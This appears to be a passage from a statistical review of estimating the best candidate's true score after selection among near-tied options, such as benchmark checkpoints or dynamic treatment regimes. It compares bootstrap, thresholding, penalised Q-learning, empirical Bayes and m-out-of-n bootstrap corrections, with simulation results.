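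Laber and colleagues illustrate the same point with simulated two-arm trials. They plot the bias of the estimated maximum, with various amounts of shrinkage, against the true treatment effect. On a common scale, the region with substantial bias looks much smaller with 100 patients than with 10. When each plot is rescaled to the width of a 90% confidence interval for the effect, the two are essentially identical. A larger trial narrows the range of effects with substantial bias and the range compatible with the data by about the same proportion.

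Exact ties may even be common in some applications. Berman and colleagues calibrated a simulation to past experiments on Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of a website, and set 82% of the versions to have no effect. With 5,700 visitors per experiment, the true gap between the two best versions averaged 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations of a single visitor's outcome, depending on the number of versions. That is only about 1.5 times the noise in the observed gap.

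### Why the data cannot reveal h

If the developer knew h, they could subtract the right bias and use the right critical value. The obvious estimate of h is √n times the observed gap. In the independent example, this estimate is normal with mean h and variance 2 for any number of items. More items do not make it more precise, because h is the gap relative to noise, and the noise shrinks as items are added.

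No other use of the item scores avoids this problem. To see why, we can compare an exact tie with a local alternative, in which the second candidate's true score is lower by h/√n and everything else is the same. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favour one case over the other. Under the tie, it behaves like hZ − h²/2, where Z is standard normal. This expression does not depend on n, so the evidence does not become overwhelming as n grows. Therefore any event whose probability goes to zero under the tie also has probability going to zero under the local alternative, a property called contiguity.

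Contiguity rules out a consistent estimate of h. Suppose an estimate converges to zero whenever the candidates are tied. Then the probability that the estimate exceeds one half goes to zero under a tie and, by contiguity, also when the true h is 1, so the estimate can't converge to 1 in that case. Tests for a tie are limited in the same way. In the independent example, the best one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects h = 1 only 17% of the time and h = 2 only 41% of the time, whether the benchmark has 500 items or five million.

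Some methods start with a test of this kind, called a pre-test, and then apply one formula to tied candidates and another to separated ones. Berman and colleagues use a pre-test that treats two options as tied if their observed gap is below 1.1 × √(2 log log N) standard errors, where N is the total number of observations. For any fixed gap, the pre-test eventually gives the right answer, because the gap grows relative to its standard error much faster than the threshold does. But a gap of h/√n stays constant relative to its standard error. At h = 2, the pre-test declares a tie about 77% of the time with a thousand observations and about 90% of the time with a billion. Berman and colleagues therefore describe the coverage of their interval as pointwise, meaning that it holds in the limit for each fixed set of true means. A developer with an unknown near-tie needs uniform coverage, which holds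 for all gaps at once when the sample is large enough.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap estimates a sampling distribution by drawing new samples from the data. A developer draws 500 items at random with replacement from the benchmark's 500, keeps each item's marks for all candidates together, and finds the winning score in the new sample. After repeating this many times, the developer uses the spread of the resampled winning scores around the original one to estimate the spread of the original around the true value. This works well for a single candidate's score, but it fails for the winner's score at a tie, however many items or resamples there are.

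The bootstrap treats the observed gap between the candidates as the true gap. If the candidates are tied, the true gap is zero, but the observed gap is typically about as large as the noise. The resamples therefore behave as if one candidate were really ahead, by an amount that depends on chance in the original sample. Because the size of the observed gap relative to the noise stays random at every sample size, the bootstrap distribution does not converge to the correct one.

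For any number of tied candidates with equal variances and equal correlations, the bootstrap estimate of the selection bias is on average only 41% of the true bias. Let m be the true bias, which is the expected maximum of the candidates' scaled errors. A resampled score contains the original error plus a fresh one of the same size, so its total error is √2 times as large. The resampled winner's scaled error therefore averages √2 m, while the original winner's averages m. The bootstrap estimates the bias as the difference between the two, which averages (√2 − 1)m.

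Berman and colleagues also describe a bootstrap correction aimed at the winner's own true score. It compares each resampled winner's score with the same candidate's score in the original data. Half of the resampled winner's excess comes from the fresh errors, so this correction averages √2 m/2, or 71% of the bias. With ten tied candidates, 500 items and ρ = 0.8, the bias is 1.41 points. The usual bootstrap correction would remove 0.58 points of it on average, and this one would remove 1.00.

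Earlier statisticians had found individual examples of this failure, and Fang and Santos gave a general rule. If the underlying estimates have a normal limit, the ordinary bootstrap works for a function of them if and only if the function is fully differentiable at their true values. A limit that is not normal, such as the maximum of two normal errors, is therefore a sign that the bootstrap fails. They also show that, under mild further conditions, the bootstrap is valid for such an estimator exactly when the estimator is regular.

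### What the impossibility results exclude

*Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2012) proves two limits that apply to every estimator, not only to the winner's score and the corrections discussed so far. When the target is not differentiable in the parameters of the data's distribution, no sequence of estimators can be locally asymptotically unbiased, which would require its average scaled error to go to zero under every local alternative. Nor can any sequence be locally α-quantile unbiased, which would require the estimator to fall on a given side of the target with the same fixed probability under every local alternative. The paper builds on earlier work that ties the existence of regular estimators to differentiability in the same way, so no regular estimator of θ exists at a tie either.

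When two observed scores have normal noise, no estimator of the larger true score, max(μ₁, μ₂), is unbiased for all true scores. An estimator's average changes smoothly with μ₁ and μ₂, because the probabilities of the observed scores change smoothly too. The maximum has a kink where μ₁ = μ₂, so the average cannot equal it everywhere. An estimator can be unbiased when the true scores are tied, but then it is biased when they are nearly tied.

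The winner's true score, averaged over selections, is a smooth function of μ₁ and μ₂, so this argument does not apply to it. Even so, it has no unbiased estimator in the two-candidate example. The bias to be removed, √2 φ(h/√2), is exactly twice the probability density of the observed gap at zero. The only correction with the right average for every h would subtract an infinite amount when the observed gap was exactly zero and nothing otherwise. A usable approximation would subtract a large amount whenever the gap fell in a narrow band around zero. Narrowing the band reduces the remaining bias but increases the variance. Laber and colleagues report a similar trade-off for θ, where removing the bias completely would drive the mean squared error to infinity.

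θ is still not especially hard to estimate, and the error of a good estimator still shrinks like 1/√n. For two tied candidates with equal standard errors, the winner's score has the same mean squared error as a single candidate's score, but part of that error comes from bias instead of variance. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, study how small the worst-case mean squared error can be for targets of this kind, which the classical theory of efficient estimation does not cover. They derive lower bounds by replacing the target with a smooth approximation. They take the square root of the smallest possible error for the approximation, subtract a term for its distance from the real target, and square the result.

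Hirano and Porter's result on quantiles is the most relevant to a reported score. It means that no lower bound on θ can have exactly 95% coverage under every local alternative. It does not rule out a bound with at least 95% coverage under all of them, and Hirano and Porter suggest one-sided quantile unbiasedness as a more realistic aim. With two independent candidates, subtracting 1.955 standard errors instead of 1.645 gives such a bound for both θ and the winner's own true score, but its coverage exceeds 95% when the candidates are far apart.

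Lower bounds are also easier to obtain than two-sided intervals. In *Parametric-Rate Inference for One-Sided Differentiable Parameters*, Luedtke and van der Laan (2018) construct an interval for θ, the largest of many parameters, by repeatedly choosing a candidate on the earlier observations and scoring it on the next one. Their upper limit is valid only if the regret of these choices shrinks faster than 1/√n. That condition holds at an exact tie, where every choice has zero regret, and at a fixed gap, where mistakes soon become rare. It fails when the gap is h/√n, because the procedure keeps choosing the worse candidate a constant share of the time, with a regret of h/√n each time. The lower limit does not need the condition, because a candidate chosen by mistake has a true score below θ, so the mistake can only lower the limit further.

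## Shrinking or penalising the maximum

The upward bias in the winner's score comes from half the observed gap between the candidates, so shrinking the gap when it is small enough to be noise should remove much of the bias. Statisticians who study treatment regimes have used this idea in four methods: hard thresholding, soft thresholding, penalised Q-learning and adaptive Q-learning.

All four change the pseudo-outcome, which is the predicted outcome under the better second treatment. It can be written as

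Ỹ = m̄₂(H₂) + w × |ĉ₂(H₂)|/2,

where m̄₂ is the average of the patient's two predicted outcomes, ĉ₂ is the estimated contrast between them, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary Q-learning has w = 1, which gives the larger prediction. With w = 0 the pseudo-outcome is the average of the two. The thresholding methods choose w from T, the absolute value of the estimated contrast divided by its standard error.

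Here the shrinkage is towards the average, but the target depends on how the analyst codes the treatments. If the codes are 0 and 1, as in the general formula of Laber and colleagues, the shrunken term is the positive part of the contrast, and the pseudo-outcome moves towards the prediction under treatment 0. A developer comparing a new prompt with an established default could likewise shrink towards the default's score. When neither of two checkpoints is a default, the average is the natural target.

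### Hard and soft thresholding

Hard thresholding sets w to 1 if T exceeds a cut-off z, and to 0 otherwise. In effect, the analyst tests whether the two treatments differ, and treats them as equal unless the test rejects. Moodie and Richardson introduced the method as "Zeroing Instead of Plugging In" in *Bias Correction in Non-Differentiable Estimating Equations for Optimal Dynamic Regimes*. They designed it for g-estimation, Robins's earlier method for estimating treatment contrasts. Zeroing has the same large-sample properties as ordinary g-estimation when no patients are tied, and substantially less bias when some are.

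The cut-off z is the tuning constant. At an exact tie, T is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and hard thresholding leaves a fraction e^(−z²/2) of the bias, which is 15% for a 5% test (z = 1.96) and 44% for a 20% test (z = 1.28).

Soft thresholding replaces the jump with a gradual change. Its inventors, Chakraborty, Murphy and Strecher (2010), in *Inference for non-regular parameters in optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, compared several estimators by how well they lead to valid confidence intervals. In soft thresholding the weight is

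w = (1 − κ/T²)₊,

and the constant κ decides how much to shrink. They recommend κ = 3, which removes any contrast smaller than √3, or 1.73, standard errors. A contrast of two standard errors keeps 25% of its size, one of three keeps 67%, and one of five keeps 88%.

Laber and colleagues derive the fraction of the large-sample bias that remains at a tie:

e^(−κ/2) − κ × ∫ (1/x) e^(−x²/2) dx, with the integral running from √κ to infinity.

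For κ = 3 the fraction is 0.073, about a 13-fold reduction. They also prove that, for any fixed true contrasts, this bias is never larger with soft thresholding than with ordinary Q-learning. The fraction falls to zero as κ grows, which seems to favour a large κ.

Simulations partly support these methods. *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2010) reprints results by Chakraborty and colleagues from six settings, each with 1,000 simulated trials of 300 patients. In one setting, the second-stage treatment had no effect on half the patients and a large effect on the other half. The bias in the first treatment's estimated effect fell from 0.040 under ordinary Q-learning to 0.019 with soft thresholding and 0.008 with hard thresholding at the 8% level. Coverage of the percentile bootstrap interval, which spans the middle 95% of the resampled estimates,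 rose from 88.4% to 93.4% with soft thresholding and 94.3% with hard thresholding.

In another setting, no patients were tied, but many had modest second-stage effects. The hybrid bootstrap, which builds the interval from the resampled errors, covered the truth 93.8% of the time without thresholding, 91.7% with soft thresholding and 88.5% with hard thresholding. Shrinkage therefore lowered coverage in a setting where ordinary Q-learning has no large-sample bias.

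### Penalising the gap during the fit

Song and colleagues object that both kinds of thresholding alter the second-stage estimates after the regression has produced them. The altered estimates do not, in general, minimise any sensible criterion, and nobody had proved that the resulting intervals were valid. Penalised Q-learning builds the shrinkage into the second-stage regression, which minimises

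Σ (Yᵢ − Q₂(H₂ᵢ, A₂ᵢ))² + Σ p(|c₂(H₂ᵢ)|),

where both sums run over patients and p is a penalty on the size of each patient's contrast. The remaining steps are those of ordinary Q-learning. Penalties in regression usually act on coefficients and select variables. This one acts on patients, and its purpose is to find those for whom the choice of second treatment makes no difference.

Song and colleagues use a penalty called the adaptive lasso, p(|c|) = λ|c|/|c⁽⁰⁾|^a, where c⁽⁰⁾ is a first estimate of the contrast from ordinary least squares. Dividing by |c⁽⁰⁾|^a makes the penalty heavier for contrasts whose first estimate is smaller. They choose λ, which sets the overall strength of the penalty, by five-fold cross-validation. Their algorithm cannot make a contrast exactly zero, so they replace any value below 0.001 with zero.

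The theory assumes that patients' histories take only a finite number of values, each with a stable share of the sample, and that the least-squares problems have well-defined solutions. The penalty must also become negligible for any fixed nonzero contrast but dominate for contrasts within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero. Under these conditions, Song and colleagues prove that the probability of setting every truly zero contrast to zero approaches one. They call this the oracle property, because the method then performs as well as if an oracle had named the tied patients in advance. Under the same conditions, the first-stage estimates have a normal limit with an explicit formula for their standard errors, so no bootstrap is necessary.

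In their own simulations, which use the same six settings, the 95% intervals from this formula covered the first treatment's effect between 94.0% and 95.5% of the time. Bias fell less consistently, from 0.044 to 0.018 in the setting where half the patients were tied, but only from 0.020 to 0.019 in one where a quarter were.

They also apply the method to 110 patients from STAR\*D, a trial of treatments for depression. The second decision was between nortriptyline and mirtazapine, and the patients fall into eight groups by earlier treatment and change in symptoms. In the four groups whose symptoms had first improved, the ordinary estimates of half the difference between the drugs ranged from 0.09 to 1.16 points on a symptom scale. The penalty reduced them to between 0 and 0.11. In the other four groups, it changed the range from 2.1 to 3.7 points to 2.5 to 2.6. Song and colleagues regard the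 larger ordinary estimates in the improved groups as bias, which assumes that the drugs' true difference there is close to zero.

The restriction to finitely many histories excludes continuous measurements such as a severity score. Goldberg, Song and Kosorok (2013), in *Adaptive Q-learning*, remove it by giving each patient's penalty a weight,

n^(1/2 + a) × (1 − n^a |c⁽⁰⁾|)₊, with a between 0 and 1/2.

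The weight is zero once the first estimate of the contrast exceeds n^(−a), and large when the estimate is near zero. The penalty pulls the fitted contrast towards exactly zero for patients on the boundary between the two treatments. They prove that the method identifies this boundary and that the estimates have normal limiting distributions. If some patients are exactly tied, the second-stage estimates are as precise as if the analyst had known the boundary's direction beforehand. They leave the choice of constants and any simulation study to later work.

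Two candidates on a benchmark have only one contrast between them, so the condition on histories holds automatically and the extension to continuous measurements adds nothing. With exponent a = 1, penalised Q-learning also reduces to soft thresholding. If D is the observed gap, the penalised estimate is the value of c that minimises a multiple of (c − D)² plus a multiple of λ|c|/|D|. The solution is D × (1 − κ/T²)₊, with κ proportional to nλ. The table shows the weight each method gives to half the gap in this case.

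| Method | Weight on half the gap | Tuning constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hard thresholding | 1 if T > z, otherwise 0 | z, usually 1.96 |
| Soft thresholding | (1 − κ/T²)₊ | κ, usually 3 |
| Penalised Q-learning, a = 1 | (1 − κ/T²)₊ | λ, by cross-validation |
| Adaptive Q-learning | 1 if the gap exceeds n^(−a), less if it does not | a and λ |

### Less bias at a tie, more beside it

The oracle property depends on identifying exact ties with probability approaching one, which requires nλ to grow without limit. By this equivalence, κ then grows without limit too, so the cut-off √κ becomes an ever larger number of standard errors.

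The rising cut-off eventually exceeds any gap of h/√n, as in the pre-test of Berman and colleagues. The contiguity argument from the previous section gives the same result for any method with the oracle property. If the probability of declaring a tie approaches one when the candidates are tied, it also approaches one when they differ by h/√n. The method then reports the average, which is h/(2√n) below the better candidate's true score. Since h can be arbitrarily large, this shortfall has no upper limit relative to the standard error.

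Laber and colleagues prove the corresponding result for soft thresholding with a fixed constant κ. Under local alternatives, the worst bias of soft thresholding grows without limit as κ rises, while that of ordinary Q-learning stays bounded. With two candidates whose true gap is just below √κ standard errors, soft thresholding usually shrinks the estimated gap to zero, and the estimate of the maximum then falls short by half the true gap. A large κ removes the bias at a tie but creates a larger bias of the opposite sign when the candidates are a few standard errors apart.

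They illustrate this with the two-arm trials mentioned earlier. Each trial splits patients evenly between two treatments, and outcomes are normal with variance one. They estimate the bias for each combination of treatment effect and constant from 1,000 simulated trials. When the treatments are equally good, larger constants give less bias. With large constants, the bias grows steeply as the true effect moves away from zero, even while the effect is within the width of a 90% confidence interval. Choosing the constant from the estimated effect does not help, because one cannot tell from the data which effect inside that interval is the true one.

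Robins and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Discussion of “Dynamic treatment regimes”*, point out that this example proves the optimal value is hard to estimate even with methods that do not depend on a correct model of the outcome. This makes the example directly relevant to benchmarks. A benchmark average involves no outcome model, so better modelling cannot remove the difficulty there either.

In *Comment on “Dynamic treatment regimes”* (Goldberg, Song and colleagues, 2014), three of the inventors of penalised Q-learning accept part of the criticism. They write that the penalty "does not solve the non-regularity issue", but that it reduced bias and improved coverage in a number of their simulations. They add that finding patients who respond equally to both treatments is useful in itself, since it directs resources to those who benefit. A developer could likewise use a near-tie as a reason to choose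 the cheaper checkpoint. The 2010 abstract claimed that the method resolves the non-regularity. The abstract of the published version, *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2015), drops that claim but still claims valid inference. The remaining claim holds for fixed true contrasts under the stated conditions, but does not extend to near-ties.

### Coverage in nine simulated trials

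Laber and colleagues also compared confidence intervals in nine models of a two-stage trial. Chakraborty and colleagues had already used six of these models, and Laber's group added three, labelled A, B and C. For each model they simulated 1,000 trials of 150 patients and computed 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples per trial. The table gives the coverage of the ordinary bootstrap and of a bootstrap around the soft-thresholded estimate. The treatment effect is the coefficient of the first treatment, and the intercept is the average level of the pseudo-outcome.

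| Model: true second-stage contrasts | Treatment effect, ordinary | Treatment effect, soft | Intercept, ordinary | Intercept, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all zero | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.892 | 0.935 |
| 2: all nearly zero | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| 3: half zero, half large | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.889 |
| 4: half nearly zero, half large | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.878 |
| 5: a quarter zero, the rest large | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.891 |
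| 6: half small, half large | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.930 | 0.620 |
| A: a quarter small, the rest large | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.936 | 0.687 |
| B: half zero, half moderate | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.686 |
| C: half nearly zero, half moderate | 0.928 | 0.762 | 0.931 | 0.663 |

The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was significantly below 95% in seven of the nine models for each quantity, though never below 89%. Soft thresholding did better than the ordinary bootstrap for the treatment effect in models 1 to 6, but much worse in B and C. In those two models, the moderate effect follows only one of the first treatments. Soft thresholding shrinks this effect, which makes that first treatment look less valuable. In model B, its intervals were about as wide on average as the ordinary bootstrap's (0.426 against 0.428), so they missed mainly because they were in the wrong place.

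Soft thresholding can give good coverage for a comparison but poor coverage for a level. In Model 6, coverage was 0.943 for the treatment effect and 0.620 for the intercept. The small contrasts in that model are about 1.8 standard errors, close to where soft thresholding performs worst. They are about equally common after either first treatment, so the resulting shortfalls largely cancel in the treatment effect but not in the intercept. A benchmark score is a level, so the intercept is the closer analogue of what a developer publishes. Soft thresholding's coverage for the intercept was significantly below 95% in all nine models.

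Laber and colleagues left hard thresholding and penalised Q-learning out of these simulations because they considered them similar to soft thresholding in theory and performance. The good coverage that Song and colleagues report is consistent with this, because they tested their method on models 1 to 6, where soft thresholding also covered the treatment effect well, and did not report the intercept. In their trials of 300 patients, the near-zero contrasts in models 2 and 4 were only about a tenth of a standard error, so setting them to zero did almost no harm. An adaptive interval and a bootstrap with smaller resamples kept about 95% coverage for both the treatment effect and the intercept in all nine models.

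### 360 correct answers against 350

Suppose two checkpoints answer 360 and 350 of 500 items correctly, for scores of 72.0% and 70.0%. They differ on 80 items. The leader gets 45 of these right and the other checkpoint gets 35. The variance of the item-by-item difference is 80/500 − 0.02² = 0.1596, so the 2-point gap has a standard error of √(0.1596/500), or 1.79 points. T is therefore 1.12, below both 1.96 and 1.73, so hard and soft thresholding both set the gap to zero and give an estimate of 71.0%.

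If the checkpoints are equally good, their average is the best estimate available. It uses all 1,000 marks, and its standard error is 1.82 points, compared with 2.01 for the leader's own score. If the leader is truly better, the average is below its true score by half its advantage, which is 1 point for a 2-point advantage and 2 points for a 4-point advantage. The observed gap of 2 points is equally far from 0 and from 4, so these data support a 4-point advantage and a tie equally well. If the leader is in fact the worse checkpoint, the average is above its true score.

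The next table gives the average error over repeated samples, in percentage points, when the standard error of the gap is 1.79. It assumes a normal model and measures error against a target, the winner's own true score. Robins and Rotnitzky argue for a similar target in the clinic, the first treatment that is best given the second-stage rule doctors will actually follow, which may not be the optimal rule.

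| True gap (standard errors) | True gap (points) | No shrinkage | Hard, z = 1.96 | Soft, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.71 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 1.8 | +0.43 | −0.23 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 3.6 | +0.10 | −0.43 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 5.4 | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.71 |

At the recommended constant, soft thresholding can understate the winner by more than the ordinary score ever overstates it. Its bias also fades slowly as the gap grows, and it still removes 19% of a gap of four standard errors. Hard thresholding leaves somewhat more bias at the tie but distorts the score less elsewhere. Its drawback is that the reported score jumps at the cut-off. If the leader wins the 80 disputed items by 48 to 32, hard thresholding reports 71.6%, the average of the two models' scores of 73.2% and 70.0%. At 49 to 31 it reports the leader's full 73.6%, so one disputed item moves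 the reported score by 2 points. The same change moves the soft-thresholded score from 71.7% to 72.3%.

Testing on more items resolves this particular case. With the same proportions on 5,000 items, T is 3.54, so hard thresholding reports 72.0% and soft thresholding reports 71.8%. But a true gap of 0.6 points on 5,000 items is as hard to judge as a gap of 2 points on 500.

The developer could turn hard thresholding into an interval by reporting the average with its own standard error when the gap is below the cut-off, and the leader's naive interval otherwise. We calculated how often this two-sided 95% interval covers the winner's true score under the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.61 in the example. Coverage is 94% at a tie, 92% at a gap of one standard error and 89% at a gap of two. With independent errors, coverage at a gap of two standard errors is 73%.

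The corresponding 95% lower bound does better, with coverage between 94% and 95% at a correlation of 0.6 and about 92% with independent errors. Averaging usually puts the estimate too low for the better candidate, which makes its true score more likely to fall above the upper end of the interval and less likely to fall below the lower end. Most of the lower bound's failures occur when the worse candidate wins, because its true score is below the average. The bound is close to valid for two well-correlated candidates, but its coverage is not guaranteed for other lists of candidates.

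### More than two candidates

Laber and colleagues also simulated trials with three second-stage treatments. They left out soft thresholding, which had not yet been extended to more than two treatments. In most of the models, the ordinary bootstrap did worse with three treatments than with two. Its coverage of the treatment effect in model B fell from 0.925 to 0.885.

One extension of hard thresholding averages the leader with every candidate that is not significantly behind it. The significance test then rejects too often, because the leader is the highest of many scores. Among ten equally good candidates with equally correlated errors, the gap between the highest and the lowest score exceeds 1.96 standard errors 63% of the time. In those cases the rule drops the lowest scores from the average and keeps the highest, which reintroduces part of the bias. A stricter cut-off would drop fewer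 candidates by mistake but average together more that really differ.

Empirical Bayes shrinkage avoids pairwise tests. It treats the candidates' true scores as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the scores themselves. Let V be the sample variance of the observed scores and e² the variance of each candidate's own error, without the part that all candidates share. The expected value of V is the variance of the true scores plus e². The fraction of the winner's observed lead over the group mean that is real can therefore be estimated as

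f̂ = (1 − e²/V)₊,

and the corrected score is the group mean plus f̂ times the winner's lead over it. This is the fraction from Hu and Tang's model of prompt selection, estimated from the benchmark's own data.

For ten candidates near 70% on 500 items with ρ = 0.8, e² is 0.84 squared percentage points. If the observed scores have a mean of 70.0% and a variance of 1.68, f̂ is one half, which moves a winning score of 72.4% halfway to the mean, to 71.2%. With two candidates, f̂ equals (1 − 1/T²)₊, which is soft thresholding with κ = 1. This shrinks the leader's 72.0% in the earlier example to 71.2%. Laber and colleagues also describe κ = 3 as an approximate empirical Bayes choice, so the constant depends on how the analyst estimates the spread.

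The strongest argument for this method is that it needs no separate correction for selection if the true scores follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the developer knows. In that case, the distribution of the winner's true score given all the observed scores already accounts for the winner having come first. A 95% interval from that distribution contains the winner's true score 95% of the time, averaged over many lists of candidates from the same population.

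That average can hide large errors for a particular list. Suppose one checkpoint has a true score of 73% and nine others have 70%. With the expected spread of scores, f̂ is about 0.52. If the best checkpoint scores 73% and the others average 70%, the corrected score is 71.7%, which is 1.3 points too low because the nine weaker checkpoints cause the correction to remove part of a real advantage as if it were luck.

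Shrinkage can also correct too little, which can leave a lower bound too high. If nine checkpoints have a true score of 70% and one has 60%, the poor one raises V to about 10.8 and f̂ to 0.92. The highest observed score among the other nine is 71.4% on average, and shrinkage lowers it only to about 71.2%. Removing the poor checkpoint would bring f̂ close to zero and remove most of the bias. A developer could therefore weaken the correction, even unintentionally, by including one early checkpoint that had no chance of being selected.

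None of these methods gives an interval with guaranteed coverage for the candidate that won. Hard thresholding and empirical Bayes can improve the point estimate when most of the leading candidates are nearly tied, but the scores are not enough to confirm that they are. An interval also depends on the spread and tails of the error distribution, and Laber and colleagues point out that reducing average bias does not provide these. *Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* (2023) reports that even in the later literature on regimes with several stages, most estimators are in general not asymptotically normal. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a corrected score therefore has no general justification.

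## Resampling fewer items than the benchmark holds

The ordinary bootstrap fails when candidates are truly tied because resampling carries over the observed gap between them as if it were a real difference. The m-out-of-n bootstrap reduces the gap's influence by drawing only m of the n items each time, since smaller resamples are noisier.

### Why smaller resamples work at a tie

A developer who wants a lower bound on the best candidate's true score would proceed as follows.

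1. Draw m items at random from the benchmark's n, keeping each item's marks for all candidates together.
2. Subtract the winning score in the full data from the winning score in the resample, and multiply by √m.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The results estimate the distribution of the winner's scaled error, √n(max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂) − θ) for two candidates.
4. Find the value q that 95% of the results fall below, and report the winner's score minus q/√n.

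The theory requires m to grow without limit as n grows, while m/n goes to zero. Both m = √n and m = n^0.9 qualify. According to *moonboot* (Dalitz and Lögler, 2025), which describes a software package for the method, drawing without replacement requires little beyond a limiting distribution for the estimator's scaled error. The estimator need not be smooth. Drawing with replacement requires further conditions.

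When two candidates have the same true score, the gap between their observed scores on n benchmark items is of order 1/√n, and resampling m items adds noise of order 1/√m. With 10,000 items and resamples of 100, that noise is about ten times as large as the observed gap, so chance determines which candidate wins a resample, as it did on the full benchmark.

The same resamples can estimate the selection bias. The developer subtracts each winner's full-data score from its resampled score, averages the differences and multiplies by √(m/n). With m = n, this is the second bootstrap correction of Berman and colleagues, which removes 71% of the bias when the candidates are tied. For smaller m, the scaled error of a resampled score combines new error from the resampling, which has the same variance as the error in the full-data score, with error carried over from the full data, which has m/n times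 that variance. If the tied candidates have equal variances and equal correlations, the correction therefore removes on average a fraction 1/√(1 + m/n) of the bias. On 500 items, that is 81% with m = 268 and 98% with m = 22.

Small resamples also hide real gaps between candidates. If the second candidate trails by h/√n, the gap becomes negligible relative to noise of order 1/√m, so the bootstrap distribution approaches that of an exact tie for any h. Chakraborty and Moodie therefore note in *Inference and Non-regularity*, a textbook chapter on treatment regimes, that the method is "not consistent under local alternatives".

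For two independent candidates, a two-sided 95% interval built this way can cover the best true score as little as 83% of the time in the limit. Nearly all the extra failures occur because the upper end is too low. The lower end is valid in the limit, because every candidate close enough to win looks tied in the resamples, which makes q at least as large as the true gaps require. The same argument applies to the winner's own true score, but it depends on m being a tiny fraction of n.

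### Choosing m from the data

Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the choice of m in the m out of n bootstrap*, call the choice of m a key issue, because a condition on what happens as n grows does not determine m for a benchmark of 500 items. They propose a data-driven rule that tries decreasing values of m and picks the one where the bootstrap distribution changes least from one value to the next.

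Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2013), in *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, tie the choice to the amount of non-regularity in the data. They test each patient's second-stage contrast against zero and let p̂ be the share of patients for whom the test finds no effect. The resample size is

m = n^((1 + α(1 − p̂))/(1 + α)),

where α > 0 sets how small m may become. If every patient has a clear best treatment, p̂ is 0 and m equals n, which gives the ordinary bootstrap. If no patient does, m falls to n^(1/(1 + α)). The tests are strict, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001, so a contrast counts as zero unless it exceeds 3.29 standard errors.

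The analyst chooses α with a double bootstrap. She first draws ordinary resamples of size n. For a given α, she then treats each resample as a data set, applies the rule for m and computes an interval. She starts with α at 0.025 and raises it in steps of 0.025 until at least 95% of these intervals contain the estimate from the original data. Chakraborty (2015) reports in *SMART Designs and Q-learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimens* that one interval took about three minutes on a two-core computer.

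Chakraborty also gives results for the nine simulated trials from the previous section, now with 300 patients each. Coverage of the first treatment's effect was between 92.1% and 94.4% with the ordinary bootstrap and between 93.9% and 96.4% with the adaptive one. When all second-stage contrasts were zero, the adaptive bootstrap raised coverage from 93.6% to 96.4% and the average interval width from 0.269 to 0.331. When most contrasts were large, as in model A, coverage was 94.4% with both methods, and the adaptive bootstrap raised the average width only from 0.314 to 0.322. In an analysis of the STAR\*D depression trial, the rule gave m = 910 for the 1,260 first-stage patients.

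With two candidates, the rule can choose only two values of m for a given α. Two candidates have a single contrast, so p̂ is either 0 or 1, and m is n when the observed gap is at least 3.29 standard errors and n^(1/(1 + α)) when it is smaller. For 500 items, the smaller size is about 430 with α = 0.025 and 22 with α = 1. The double bootstrap that chooses α draws its first-level samples from data in which the candidates are separated by their observed gap, so it checks coverage at that gap and not at the unknown true one. Dalitz and Lögler tried a similar method on other estimators and found that the estimated coverage was usually either far too low or almost 100%, which made the method hard to use.

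Analysts often keep m large. In *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding*, Trenou, Mésidor and colleagues (2025) estimate treatment rules from observational data and choose m with Bickel and Sakov's rule. They consider only values of at least about half the sample size, citing the experience of Chakraborty and colleagues. Resamples this large remove less of the distortion at a tie but preserve more of the real differences.

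### From treatment effects to the value of the chosen rule

The 2013 method gives intervals for the coefficients of the first-stage model. A developer needs an interval for the winner's true score, which corresponds instead to the value of the rule the analyst estimated. Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2014), in *Inference about the expected performance of a data-driven dynamic treatment regime*, extend the method to this value. They point out that the value, like the winner's true score, depends on the data, and that the ordinary bootstrap ignores the resulting variability. They again choose m by a double bootstrap, and report considerably better coverage than the ordinary bootstrap in simulated trials.

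Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment strategy*, note that the intervals are wide because they shrink in proportion to 1/√m rather than 1/√n, and that the analyst must choose m to balance width against coverage. Halving the width takes 16 times as many patients if m = √n and 4.7 times as many if m = n^0.9, compared with four times as many for an ordinary interval.

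The interval is wider because of how the method scales the bootstrap errors. Chakraborty and Moodie's interval for the first-stage coefficients multiplies the errors in the resamples by √m, finds their percentiles, and then divides those percentiles by √m. Dalitz and Lögler divide by √n instead, as in step 4 above, so their interval narrows at the usual rate. Dividing by √m makes the interval wider by a factor of √(n/m), which is 1.37 for resamples of 268 items from a benchmark of 500 and 4.8 for resamples of 22. The extra width protects a lower bound when the approximation is poor, but a developer with a clear winner would also get a wider interval unless the rule for choosing m set it equal to n in that case.

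### A correction for every place on a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues apply the m-out-of-n bootstrap to public leaderboards. They rank all the models in each resample and estimate the selection bias at every rank, since models low on the list tend to have been unlucky. The adjustment for rank k is

b̂(k) = √(m/n) × average over resamples of (resampled score − original score of the same model),

where the model is whichever one takes rank k in that resample. For the winner, k = 1, and this is the bias correction described above. They use m = n^0.9, rounded down, and 5,000 resamples drawn with replacement. The result targets the winner's own true score.

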